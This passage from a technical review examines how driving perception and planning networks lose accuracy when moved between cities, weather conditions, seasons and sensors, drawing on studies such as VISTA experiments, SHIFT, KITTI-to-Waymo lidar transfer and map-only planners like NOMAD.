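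| Measure | Singapore only | Synthetic images, Singapore captions | Synthetic images, Boston captions | Real images from both cities | Gap closed with Boston captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, AP | 10.2 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 16.5 | 46% |
| Detection, NDS | 28.1 | 32.0 | 34.0 | 34.8 | 87% |
| Map labelling, mIoU | 43.5 | 46.1 | 50.8 | 76.0 | 23% |
| Collision rate | 0.442% | 0.436% | 0.350% | 0.373% | more than all |
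| L2 error | 1.05 m | 1.17 m | 0.98 m | 0.87 m | 35% |

The gap in the last column is the difference between training on Singapore alone and training on both cities. Synthetic images with Singapore captions also improved detection and map labelling, so only part of the improvement comes from Boston's style. Switching to Boston captions closed a further 29 per cent of the gap in AP, 29 per cent in NDS and 15 per cent in map labelling.

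The planning results are harder to interpret. Adding synthetic images with Singapore captions increased the L2 error. The collision rate fell below that of the planner trained on both cities, but ordinary image augmentation, which uses no information about Boston, lowered it almost as far, to 0.353 per cent. The reduction is therefore weak evidence that the planner needed information about Boston's appearance.

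### Whether the gap measures the move

The networks trained on both cities also had more data, with 28,130 training samples compared with 12,435 from Singapore alone. In *CityGen*'s results, going from half to all of the real Singapore data raised AP by 0.6 points and map labelling by 2.1, compared with gaps of 6.3 and 32.5. It also reduced L2 error by 0.13 metres, compared with a gap of 0.17. The quantity of data could therefore explain much of the planning gap, but probably not the gaps in detection and map labelling.

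The gap of 32.5 points in map labelling may have another cause. All the Boston recordings come from one district, the Seaport, so the training data for a network trained on some of them probably includes many of the streets in the test. The network can memorize where the lanes run instead of inferring it from the images. *CityGen* also describes its test set in one place as all the Boston scenes and in another as a held-out set. If it used all of them, the networks trained on both cities were tested on scenes they had been trained on. In either case, 76.0 is too high an estimate of what a network could achieve on new streets in Boston.

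### Whether Boston's geometry enters the images

How much of the gain can be attributed to appearance depends on whether the synthetic images show Singapore's streets or Boston's. Most of the description suggests Singapore's. The method needs boxes around the road users, but the paper claims to use no labels from Boston and stresses that the existing labels stay valid after the change of style. However, one caption describes the images as matching the target city's "appearance and layout". The paper also doesn't state which images the researchers used to train the diffusion model. If those images included Boston scenes with maps and boxes, the model could have learned something about Boston's geometry even if it drew Singapore's streets.

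The outline also fixes only lanes and road users. The diffusion model can change the height of buildings, the shape of trees and the width of the pavement to suit a caption. It must fit each vehicle into its box, but it can draw a different type of vehicle. Some of the gain from Boston captions could therefore come from new shapes, not only from new colours and light.

If the layouts come from Singapore, the synthetic images show Boston-style streets with traffic on the left. The planner then never trains on right-hand traffic before its test in Boston, and no change of style can make up for that. The remaining gap may also come partly from aspects of Boston's appearance that a short caption leaves out, such as the exact light on a winter afternoon. The improvement from Boston captions is therefore better read as a rough minimum for the effect of appearance in this experiment, provided that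 the captions added little of Boston's geometry to the images.

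## One factor at a time in simulation

A restyled image changes the weather or the light but keeps the street, so it can't show how much the same planner's performance would drop on a new street. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested both kinds of change on the same driving networks. They varied setting (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals.

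The tests ran in VISTA, a simulator that works from recordings of real drives. At each step it calculates where the car has moved and finds the recorded frame from the nearest position. It then projects that frame into three dimensions and redraws it from the car's new viewpoint (*VISTA 2.0*, 2021). The tests are closed-loop, and the snow and darkness in the images are real. But changing the season or time of day requires a different recording, which may cover a different stretch of road.

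### Conditions and scores

Each test condition $e$ is a list of five values, one per factor. The distance between two conditions is the number of values that differ:

$$k(e, e') = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}[e_i \neq e'_i]$$

Each term is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match. For a network trained on rural roads on dry summer days with other cars, a rural summer night is one change away, an urban summer night is two, and an urban summer night with animals is three.

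The five factors allow 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 conditions, and the study's most detailed table covers 16 of them. In those 16, night occurs only in summer, rain occurs only in the city in summer, and snow occurs in all the winter conditions and no others.

Mallak and Maalouf run 100 episodes in each condition. In each episode, the network controls the steering and throttle for up to 200 steps, or 6.7 seconds at 30 steps a second. An episode ends early if, for example, the car hits something or leaves its lane, so a car that lasts 150 steps has completed 75 per cent of it. They also define success more strictly, as completing all 200 steps, but scores such as 96.6 per cent look more like average completion. Such short episodes are an easy test, because a car that hardly steers might last several seconds on a straight road.

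### The average drops

These are the average losses when one factor changes, as a percentage of each network's score in its training condition:

| Change | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Night to day | 67% |
| Autumn to spring | 85% |

On these figures, a new setting reduces performance as much as nightfall does and over four times as much as rain, but the rows don't all describe the same networks. Rain occurs only in the city, so a network trained on rural roads can't encounter it without also changing setting. The 7 per cent drop for rain must therefore come from networks that had already trained on urban streets, and the one whose scores appear in the detailed table also had a frozen encoder. The rural-to-urban average includes weaker networks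 without a frozen encoder.

The 85 per cent drop from autumn to spring seems too large to be an effect of season, since the drop from summer to spring is 15 per cent. The only autumn-trained network that Mallak and Maalouf name was trained on a single recording, so it may have learned the features of that road rather than those of autumn.

Part of the drop at night may come from the simulator. *Drive Anywhere* (Wang, Maalouf and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with VISTA, found that a network had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulated images. When the car strays far from the recorded path, the simulator has nothing to draw in some places and leaves them black. The network used these black areas as a sign that the car had left the centre of the lane. They would be harder to see at night, so a network could lose a cue that doesn't exist on real roads.

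### With a frozen encoder

The averages conceal a large difference between networks. Mallak and Maalouf trained one network on features from a frozen BLIP-2, a model pretrained on images and text. In *See Less, Drive Better*, Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) tested two more under nearly the same conditions, one without a pretrained encoder and one with BLIP-2. BLIP-2 produces features for each patch of an image, and the driving network received those of only a random half of the patches in every frame. All three networks were trained on rural roads on dry summer days and scored 100 per cent in those conditions.

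| Test condition | No pretrained encoder | Frozen BLIP-2 | Frozen BLIP-2, half the patches hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, autumn | 90 | 96.6 | 96 |
| Rural, spring | 84 | 98.2 | 98 |
| Rural, winter with snow | 14 | 99.1 | 99 |
| Rural, summer night | 30 | 92.1 | 92 |
| Urban, dry summer day | 55 | 60.6 | 82 |
| Urban, summer rain | 69 | 80.7 | 83 |
| Urban, summer night | 45 | 84.8 | 87 |

The first and third columns also involve car models that were not in the networks' training data, so even their one-factor tests change more than one thing.

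Without a pretrained encoder, snow and darkness reduce performance far more than the city does. With BLIP-2 the order reverses, and performance drops by 1 point in snow, 8 at night and 39 in the city on a dry day. The losses from changes in appearance nearly vanish, as they did in navdream with a frozen DINOv3, but the loss from the change of setting remains large. BLIP-2's training images must have included city streets as well as snow, so the remaining loss is unlikely to come from the encoder being unfamiliar with how cities look.

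BLIP-2 tolerated snow and darkness but needed about 2.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. DINO, an encoder pretrained on images alone, took about 40 milliseconds per image and still averaged 84.0 per cent across unfamiliar conditions, compared with 88.5 for BLIP-2 and 57.2 for the best network without a pretrained encoder.

### Why combined changes don't add up

For the BLIP-2 network in the middle column, switching from rural roads to the city lowers the daytime score by 39.4 points, and switching from day to night lowers the rural score by 7.9. If these losses added up, the network would score 52.7 in the city at night, but it scores 84.8, which is 24 points higher than in the city by day.

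Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges stand out again at night. The night recording may also follow an easier street. Either could also explain why, averaged across networks, performance drops by 29 per cent in the city at night, slightly less than with the change to the city or to night alone.

Large losses from separate factors can't add up, because a score can't fall below zero. For the network without a pretrained encoder, changing the city lowers the score by 45 points and night lowers it by 70. These sum to 115 points on a 100-point scale, but the actual loss from both together is 55.

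Other combinations look worse than their parts. Performance drops by an average of 81 per cent when networks trained on spring days are tested on summer nights. Mallak and Maalouf interpret this as season and darkness making each other's effects worse, but the 16 conditions include no spring nights, so they don't show how much darkness alone would affect a spring-trained network. The 31 per cent drop from day to night comes from networks trained in summer.

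The mix of conditions also explains why the BLIP-2 network appears to improve with a third change. Its average score is 89.0 per cent after one change, 87.6 after two and 89.8 after three. Its worst condition, the dry urban day, appears once in the one-change group (with cars) and once in the two-change group (with animals), but not in the three-change group. Without those two scores, the average falls with each change, from 96 to 92 to 90.

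### What the urban score measures

Moving from a rural road to an urban street changes the appearance of the scene as well as its layout, because the urban street has façades, kerbs, painted markings and the hard-edged shadows of buildings.

The other urban scores make layout alone an even less likely cause. The BLIP-2 network scores 20 points higher in urban rain than on the dry urban day, and 24 points higher at night, although rain and darkness don't change a city's layout. The gap between urban recordings is three times the drop that darkness causes on rural roads. The dry drive may have sharper bends, or the problem may be shadows from direct sun, which disappear in rain and at night. If shadows are the problem, part of the drop that seems to come from the city would be due to an appearance shift.

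Few recordings are available to average out such differences. The conditions in *Drive Anywhere*, which the two later studies largely repeat, come from about two hours of real driving. Ignoring whether a scene involves cars or animals leaves eight combinations of place, season, weather and light, with about 15 minutes of driving each on average.

The way the driving network learns also affects the scores. Hiding half the patches left the rural scores about the same as in the middle column but raised the score on the dry urban day by 21 points. Mallak and colleagues tried nine variants of this method, changing how many patches were hidden or how they were hidden. The variants scored between 53 and 82 per cent on the dry urban day and between 95 and 99 per cent in snow. A single urban score of 60.6 is therefore a poor estimate of how much performance drops in a city.

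Mallak and Maalouf also trained the BLIP-2 network on more than one condition, which gives a rough in-domain reference:

| Test condition | Trained on rural days | Rural days and nights | Rural days and nights, urban days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural night, animals | 86.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| Urban dry day, cars | 60.6 | 70.1 | – |
| Urban dry day, animals | 63.6 | – | 87.5 |
| Urban rain, cars | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
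| Urban night, animals | 86.0 | – | 86.8 |

On rural nights with animals, the network trained only by day lost 14 points, but so did one trained on rural nights, so the loss reflects difficulty and there is no sign of a transfer drop. On dry urban days with animals, training on urban days recovered 24 of the 36 points lost, so most of that loss is a transfer drop and the rest is difficulty.

This is the study's best evidence that the setting matters more than darkness when the encoder is frozen. It doesn't show how much of the 24 points is due to layout, because the network also learned the city's appearance from the added recordings. Adding only rural night recordings raised the score on dry urban days with cars by 9.5 points, although they contain no city streets, so some of the urban loss may come from training on too little variety.

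The tests leave out much of what differs between cities. The car follows a lane and avoids obstacles, but it never has to give way at a junction or switch to the other side of the road. Mallak and Maalouf list simulation and their coarse, discrete factors as limitations. For example, "urban" covers everything from wide avenues to alleys, and "day" covers every height of the sun.

### Whether winter training helps

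In another test, Mallak and Maalouf trained three networks without a pretrained encoder, each on five recordings from a different season:

| Training condition | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural summer, dry | 65.5 | 50.0 | 36.3 |
| Rural spring, dry | 77.0 | 40.6 | 27.7 |
| Rural winter, snow | 98.0 | 49.1 | 40.5 |

They conclude that winter training gives the best protection when only one factor changes. The first column seems to support this, but the networks faced different tests. Snow and winter always occur together, so moving to another season changes two factors. The only condition one change away from a snowy winter day with cars is a snowy winter day with animals, while the summer network's one-change tests include switching to night and switching to the city.

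The middle column is more informative. For the winter network, it covers the three dry rural days in spring, summer and autumn, which are two changes away from its training conditions. The network averaged 49 per cent on those days, so it lost half its score when the snow was gone. CADC+ is better suited to testing snow separately because it pairs real snowy drives with clear ones.

The study's figure for the benefit of more data has a similar flaw. The average score in unfamiliar conditions rises by 11.8 points when the number of training recordings goes from five to 14, but the five are from spring and the 14 from summer. The gain is 4.8 points when both sets are from summer. A network trained on a single autumn recording scored 51.5, six points more than the one trained on five spring recordings, so the choice of recordings can matter more than the number.

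### SHIFT

Simulation can supply combinations of conditions that are missing from real driving data. The synthetic dataset *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) includes 4,250 drives of 50 seconds each, generated in the simulator CARLA with conditions held constant during each drive. The researchers chose the time of day, the weather, and the numbers of vehicles and pedestrians independently for each drive. Rainy drives therefore have about the same mix of traffic and daylight as dry ones, so a difference in score is much easier to attribute to the rain.

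SHIFT tests perception, not driving. These are the scores of two networks trained only on clear daytime images, one that labels every pixel and one that detects objects:

| Condition | Labelling, mIoU | Detection, AP |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 83.6 | 46.9 |
| Partly cloudy | 79.3 | 47.4 |
| Overcast | 79.4 | 41.1 |
| Fog | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 41.3 |
| Dawn and dusk | 60.8 | 37.3 |
| Night | 42.8 | 15.4 |

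Changing only a scene's appearance can reduce a score by half or more. Cloud has little effect, but night reduces the labelling score by about half and the detection score by about two-thirds. No network was trained at night for comparison, so these losses include the difficulty of night scenes as well as the effect of testing in conditions that differ from training.

Whether rain or fog does more harm depends on the task. Rain hurts labelling more, partly because the network mislabels a quarter of the sky as buildings in rain, compared with 2 per cent in fog. Fog hurts detection more, because the detector's confidence in distant or faint objects falls below its threshold and it misses them. AP for cars drops by 74 per cent in fog and 40 per cent in rain.

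SHIFT also sets the sun elevation directly, from 90° above the horizon to 5° below it. Dawn and dusk, at elevations from 4° to −1°, lower mIoU by 23 points and AP by 10. "Night" runs from −2° to −5°, when a real street would still be in civil twilight, so the label may not match real darkness. Day covers everything from 5° to 90°, so the scores don't separate London's midday sun in December, at 15°, from Singapore's, at 65°, although the dataset would allow it.

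How large such drops are also depends on how the simulator draws the weather. For the same labelling network, Sun and colleagues compared SHIFT with real images from the American dataset BDD100K and with VIPER, a dataset made from a video game:

| Dataset | Loss at night | Loss in rain |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, real | 57% | 22% |
| SHIFT, simulated | 49% | 35% |
| VIPER, video game | 7% | 11% |

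SHIFT comes much closer than VIPER to the real loss at night, but it overstates the loss in rain. The real figures may also include the effect of differences between streets.

As in VISTA, the training method affects how much performance a network loses when conditions change. In a smaller experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a labelling network to outline individual objects as well. Its score rose from 69.1 to 74.8 on clear days and from 24.9 to 45.1 on average in the other conditions. The extra task added no images of bad weather, so the network must have learned features that depend less on clear daylight.

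Later work has used SHIFT mainly to test networks that adapt to changing conditions. Sun and colleagues found that adapting to rain without labels raised the labelling score from 54.6 to 61.0, and to 64.9 when the rain increased in steps, but adapting to fog lowered it. A network that adapted while driving into the night also lost accuracy by day and didn't recover it when daylight returned. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) reports that TENT, the method used in that test, often does worse on SHIFT than no adaptation at all, and proposes a method with more stable gains. For object detection, *Continual Adaptation* (2025) generates some of the network's parameters to suit the current conditions, and *TTA-DAME* (2025) combines three specialised detectors. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*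 (2025) splits SHIFT into day, night, rain, fog and overcast so a network can learn them one after another.

SHIFT has no snow, seasons or changes in foliage, and its published scores compare conditions rather than locations. But it covers eight locations, so researchers could train a network in one on clear days, then test it there in rain and in another location on a clear day, with the same camera and mix of vehicles. They would also need in-domain references. The second location would still differ in façades and trees as well as roads, unless the researchers gave both locations the same surfaces.

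## Drops caused by geometry and behaviour

Most of the experiments so far changed the look of the streets along with the city, so light, trees and façades remained possible causes of any drop in performance. These causes are easier to rule out when a system doesn't use camera images. Shadows and glare don't affect a lidar-only detector, and some planners receive only a map and the positions of other road users.

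### German and American cars

In an early and influential study, *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained lidar detectors on five datasets and tested each detector on all five. The datasets were KITTI, from Germany; Argoverse, from Miami and Pittsburgh; Lyft, from Palo Alto; nuScenes; and Waymo's main dataset. Their main detector, PointRCNN, uses no images.

The detector trained on KITTI had an AP for cars of 12.6 on Waymo, compared with 67.7 for a detector trained on Waymo. Weather and darkness can't explain all such losses, because detectors lost 31 to 33 points when moved between KITTI and Lyft, which both contain only clear daytime drives.

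A detection counted as correct only if its box and the true box had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.7. When Wang, Chen and colleagues lowered this threshold to 0.4 on KITTI, the detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. Those detectors had located the German cars, but their boxes were inaccurate. The boxes from the Waymo-trained detector were close to the size of the cars in Waymo.

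A lidar measures only the sides of a car that face it, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars it met in training. If the predicted box has the right direction and completely encloses the true one, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{l\,w\,h}{l'\,w'\,h'}$$

where $l$, $w$ and $h$ are the true length, width and height, and $l'$, $w'$ and $h'$ are the predicted ones. The three errors multiply. A box that is 13 per cent too large in every dimension has an IoU of 0.69 and counts as a miss, even if its centre is perfect. Seen from above, where height doesn't matter, the same box scores 0.78 and passes.

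Common standard car boxes measure 3.9 by 1.6 by 1.56 metres for KITTI and 4.7 by 2.1 by 1.7 metres for Waymo. Drawing the Waymo box around a car the size of the KITTI box gives an IoU of 0.58.

### Matching the average car size

Wang, Chen and colleagues then corrected the training data. They resized each car's lidar points and box by the difference in average car size between the training and target datasets, and trained the detector further on the result. This method requires no labels from the target city, only its average car size, which sales figures could supply. The table gives AP for cars up to 70 metres away, including partly hidden ones.

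| Trained on → tested on | Before | After | Trained on the target | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → Argoverse | 22.2 | 37.1 | 42.8 | 72% |
| KITTI → nuScenes | 8.8 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 60% |
| KITTI → Lyft | 34.2 | 53.5 | 65.5 | 62% |
| KITTI → Waymo | 12.6 | 49.4 | 67.7 | 67% |
| Argoverse → KITTI | 33.3 | 41.9 | 66.7 | 26% |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 10.1 | 30.8 | 66.7 | 37% |
| Lyft → KITTI | 33.9 | 58.9 | 66.7 | 76% |
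| Waymo → KITTI | 12.6 | 49.7 | 66.7 | 69% |

In six of the eight cases, one correction for average size closed most of the gap. The two exceptions were the detectors trained on Argoverse and nuScenes, the datasets with the sparsest lidar data. Argoverse combines two 32-line lidars whose lines nearly coincide, and nuScenes has a single 32-line lidar.

The size correction had to be made through training. Adding the size difference directly to the predicted boxes lowered the Waymo-trained detector's AP on KITTI from 12.6 to 4.1. The detector already predicted slightly smaller boxes for German cars, so adding the full difference made them too small.

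The remaining drop of 5 to 36 points includes the effects of different lidars, roads and weather, and of differences in car shape that an average can't capture. In another test, Wang, Chen and colleagues gave each detected car its true box size but left its position and direction unchanged. This raised AP to 59.1 for transfer from KITTI to Waymo and to 60.7 for the reverse, within 9 and 6 points of the local detectors. The local detectors also make size errors, which weren't corrected, so other causes probably account for somewhat more than 6 to 9 points.

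### Later tests of the car-size finding

Later methods were designed to make detectors less dependent on one typical car size. Two of them, ST3D and ST3D++, randomly enlarge or shrink cars during training, according to *CornerPoint3D* (2025). Eskandar (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, tested random scaling with the SECOND detector, trained on Waymo. Scaling raised AP for cars from 16.4 to 41.9 on KITTI, but lowered it from 18.7 to 14.1 on nuScenes and from 57.4 to 49.0 on Waymo itself.

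Eskandar had more success with the anchor, a preset box that many detectors adjust to fit each object. Changing the anchor's size after training, without retraining the network, had these effects on AP for cars:

| Detector | Waymo → KITTI | Waymo → nuScenes | nuScenes → KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 16.4 → 66.8 | 18.7 → 21.3 | 5.0 → 41.6 |
| PointPillars | 10.5 → 65.1 | 21.0 → 23.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
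| Voxel R-CNN | 18.3 → 59.5 | 19.5 → 21.3 | 8.7 → 29.0 |
| PV-RCNN | 9.7 → 40.9 | 20.1 → 22.3 | 14.8 → 26.7 |

The middle column is a control because cars in Waymo and nuScenes have similar average sizes. The new anchor added only 2 to 3 points there, compared with 31 to 55 points between Waymo and KITTI, where sizes differ most. These results support the 2020 finding, using different detectors and a different remedy.

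Car size matters greatly between Germany and the United States, but much less between datasets with similar cars, such as Waymo's main dataset and Kirkland. It should therefore cause little trouble in a move from Boston to Pittsburgh.

The gains from resizing the anchor don't reflect car size alone either. Eskandar chose each anchor by trying sizes on labelled data from the target, so the results show what is possible with the right choice. The best anchor was also always smaller than the one used in training, even when the target's cars were larger. If the anchor only compensated for local car size, the best one should have been larger in those cases.

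A detector can also seem to transfer well for the wrong reason. *GBlobs* (2025) describes a SECOND detector, trained on KITTI's small and mid-size cars, that confidently detected an aerial work platform in Waymo although its training data contained nothing similar. The paper presents this as an example of height bias, in which the detector relies on the position of points instead of the object's shape.

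### Sensor, rain and car size in one study

Eskandar's main experiment compared nine detectors across several kinds of change. Separating the sensor from the place is difficult with real recordings. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) found no dataset that had recorded the same scenes from two types of vehicle at once, and simulated one with two camera layouts. Eskandar instead deleted laser lines from KITTI's scans, the method Sanchez and colleagues used. These are PV-RCNN's results for cars:

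| Change | Main difference | AP | Trained on the target | Transfer drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, half the laser lines | Sensor | 77.6 | 81.5 | 4 |
| KITTI, a quarter of the lines | Sensor | 54.1 | 72.7 | 19 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | Sensor | 20.4 | 37.9 | 17 |
| Waymo → Kirkland | Rain | 54.3 | Similar or lower | About 0 |
| Waymo → KITTI | Car size | 16.6 | About 81 | About 65 |

The last reference is approximate because it comes from the detector trained and tested on KITTI with half the laser lines, and detection should be at least as easy on the full scans.

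Car size produced by far the largest drop. Pedestrians vary less in size between countries, and in the move from Waymo to KITTI, PV-RCNN scored 50.2 for pedestrians but only 16.6 for cars, although KITTI also requires an IoU of only 0.5 for pedestrians, compared with 0.7 for cars. In rainy Kirkland, the model scored higher for cars (54.3) than for pedestrians (25.8).

The Kirkland result fills a gap in the earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues, which included no detector trained there. In a separate set of runs, PV-RCNN's AP for vehicles fell from 71.2 on Waymo's main dataset to 55.5 in Kirkland. Training on Kirkland data did not remove this loss. Across the nine detectors, training on mostly dry Waymo data worked about as well in Kirkland as training on Kirkland's own rainy scans, and often better, especially for pedestrians.

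One possible reason is that Kirkland is a small dataset. Even the fifth of Waymo's data that Eskandar used has about three times as many labelled vehicles and 20 times as many labelled pedestrians, so the local detector is a weak reference. But a detector trained on both datasets did no better, at 54.2 for vehicles. Most of the loss in rain therefore seems to come from missing information rather than unfamiliarity, unlike the camera networks' loss on ACDC.

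### Planners without images

A planner can fail in a new city even when it is given the exact position of everything around it. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues tested this with a planner whose inputs are its own motion and goal, the state of nearby vehicles, and the surrounding lanes and road edges. As with Shifts, appearance could affect the planner only through errors in the recorded positions.

The NOMAD study trained one planner in Boston and another in Singapore to imitate human drivers, using 3,200 nine-second scenarios from each city. In the closed-loop test, a vehicle succeeds if it comes within 2 metres of its goal before time runs out. The third row uses a mirror image of the target city's map, so that traffic keeps to the side the planner learned. The last row gives results after adaptation with NOMAD, the study's new method.

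| Planner | Success in Boston | Success in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the same city | 55.8% | 55.5% |
| Trained in the other city | 36.7% | 42.3% |
| Trained in the other city, mirrored map | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| Trained in the other city, adapted with NOMAD | 72–89% | 87–94% |

Planners trained locally on equal amounts of data did equally well in the two cities, so differences in difficulty hardly affect the comparison. The transfer drop is 13 points in Singapore and 19 in Boston, and none of it comes from how the cities look.

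Mirroring the map recovered less than 2 points in each direction, so the switch in driving side explains only about a tenth of the drop here. Naeinian and colleagues had suggested that switch as the reason their camera-based planner failed in Singapore. Some vehicles drifted into oncoming traffic and crashed head-on, but leaving the road was far more common. The Boston-trained planner left the road in 36 per cent of its Singapore scenarios and collided in 4 per cent. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues point to Singapore's narrower lanes as one cause.

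NOMAD adapts a planner without recordings of human driving from the new city. It simulates traffic on the city's map, with copies of the planner driving all the vehicles. Each copy earns a reward for reaching its goal and a penalty for colliding or leaving the road. A further penalty keeps it close to the human-like driving it learned in its original city.

The adapted scores reflect more than adaptation to a new city, because training in simulation evidently improves the planner's driving in general. The scores are well above those of the local planners, and the best exceed the 88 per cent success rate of recorded human drives replayed through the simulator's limited set of movements. Training on Boston's map instead of Singapore's also improved the planner's performance in Singapore, but much less, so the local map matters too. A planner moved from Singapore to Pittsburgh reached 80 to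 86 per cent after adaptation, again well above its unadapted score. Gains were similar for a move from Boston to Pittsburgh, two cities where traffic keeps to the right.

Adding human drives from Singapore to the training gave only a modest further improvement. This suggests that road layout matters more than local habits, but the main test could hardly have detected an effect of habits. The same planner controls every moving vehicle in that test, so a planner trained on Boston and tested in Singapore meets other cars that also drive as if in Boston. The 13-point drop is therefore mostly due to road geometry. All the Singapore training and test scenarios come from the One-North district, so part of the drop may be specific to a few streets.

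### A hard city and an unfamiliar one

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) used the Diffusion Planner, which also receives no images, in *To Route or to Adapt?*. The planner's inputs are the recent motion of nearby vehicles, the lanes, static objects and the route (*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, 2025). A version for Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses tracked objects, a map, the route and traffic signals (*An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

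Li and colleagues took a planner already trained on nuPlan and trained it further on three of the dataset's four cities, leaving out a different city each time. They measured the farthest each planned path strayed sideways from the line of its starting lane within eight seconds. The table gives the average in metres over 50 scenes per city and three training runs.

| City left out | Boston | Pittsburgh | Las Vegas | Singapore |
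|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.17 | 4.51 | 1.86 | 8.64 |
| Boston | 1.63 | 3.15 | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Pittsburgh | 1.71 | 3.40 | 1.37 | 5.61 |
| Las Vegas | 1.71 | 3.27 | 1.34 | 5.44 |
| Singapore | 1.71 | 3.49 | 1.42 | 5.60 |

Measured by average error, planners do worse in Singapore much more because the city is hard than because it is unfamiliar. The planner not trained on Singapore had an average error of 5.6 metres there, against 2.2 metres in its three training cities. But the planners that did train on Singapore averaged 5.1 to 5.6 metres there, so leaving it out added about 0.2 metres, well within the variation between runs (0.78 metres). A separate set of single runs gave a larger difference, 5.9 metres without Singapore in training against 5.3 to 5.4 with it, but this is still small compared with the gap between cities.

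However, a city is left out only during the further training. The original planner may well have already learned from Singapore, in which case the city was not new to it. The measure is also a poor guide to errors, because a car that turns a corner correctly moves far from the line of its starting lane. Singapore's higher figure may partly reflect more bends and turns.

A lower figure doesn't mean better driving either. In nuPlan's closed-loop simulator, the further training made the planner worse in all four held-out cities. In Singapore, its score fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and its score for staying on the drivable area fell from 0.97 to 0.76.

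The main experiment in the same study shows how much layout can matter without any change of climate. Li and colleagues tested an Autoware version of the planner on three new maps in Aichi Prefecture, Japan. The sideways distance averaged 4.5 metres on a research campus, 4.8 metres in a suburb and 31.9 metres in an open park. Unlike all the training areas, the park did not have paired lanes in opposite directions.

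They then trained part of the planner on altered versions of its original maps, with lanes rotated by up to 45 degrees, centre lines bent and some lane boundaries removed. This changes only the layout, so it is the geometric counterpart of restyling an image. The best combination of components cut the distance in the park to 11.1 metres without any training scenes from the park. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the test had only 24 scenes across the three maps and the results in the park varied greatly.

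### Why the drops don't fit in one ranking

A detector's score fell 55 points when it was moved from KITTI to Waymo, and HRNet's fell 36 points in fog. The first score is AP for boxes around cars, and the second is an average over 19 classes that include sky and buildings, so the two drops don't show that car size matters more than fog. Even for the same detector and datasets, the drop shrinks from 55 points to 39 if the boxes are compared from above, and a loose overlap threshold would remove most of it.

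Expressing the drops as percentages doesn't make success rates and errors comparable, because a success rate can't fall below zero, while an error in metres has no upper limit. In Singapore, the Boston-trained planner without images kept 76 per cent of the local planner's success rate, while LAW, which plans from images, had 6.7 times the local planner's error.

The drops also depend on the model. In navdream, a frozen encoder cut LTF's drop from 8.5 points to 0.9. Changing one preset box size recovered 50 points for SECOND. In the simulated move from rural to urban roads, hiding half of each image's patches recovered about 20 points. A ranking of causes based on one system could therefore be reversed for another.

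The baselines also differ. The car-size experiments have an in-domain reference, navdream compares a planner's results with its own results on the original images, and Shifts and SHIFT have no model trained in the new conditions.

Finally, researchers choose how severe each change is. Fog with a visibility of 50 metres would reduce performance more than fog with a visibility of 500 metres, and a move from Karlsruhe to Phoenix changes car size more than a move to Paris would. There is no common unit for comparing an amount of fog with an extra 80 centimetres of car length.
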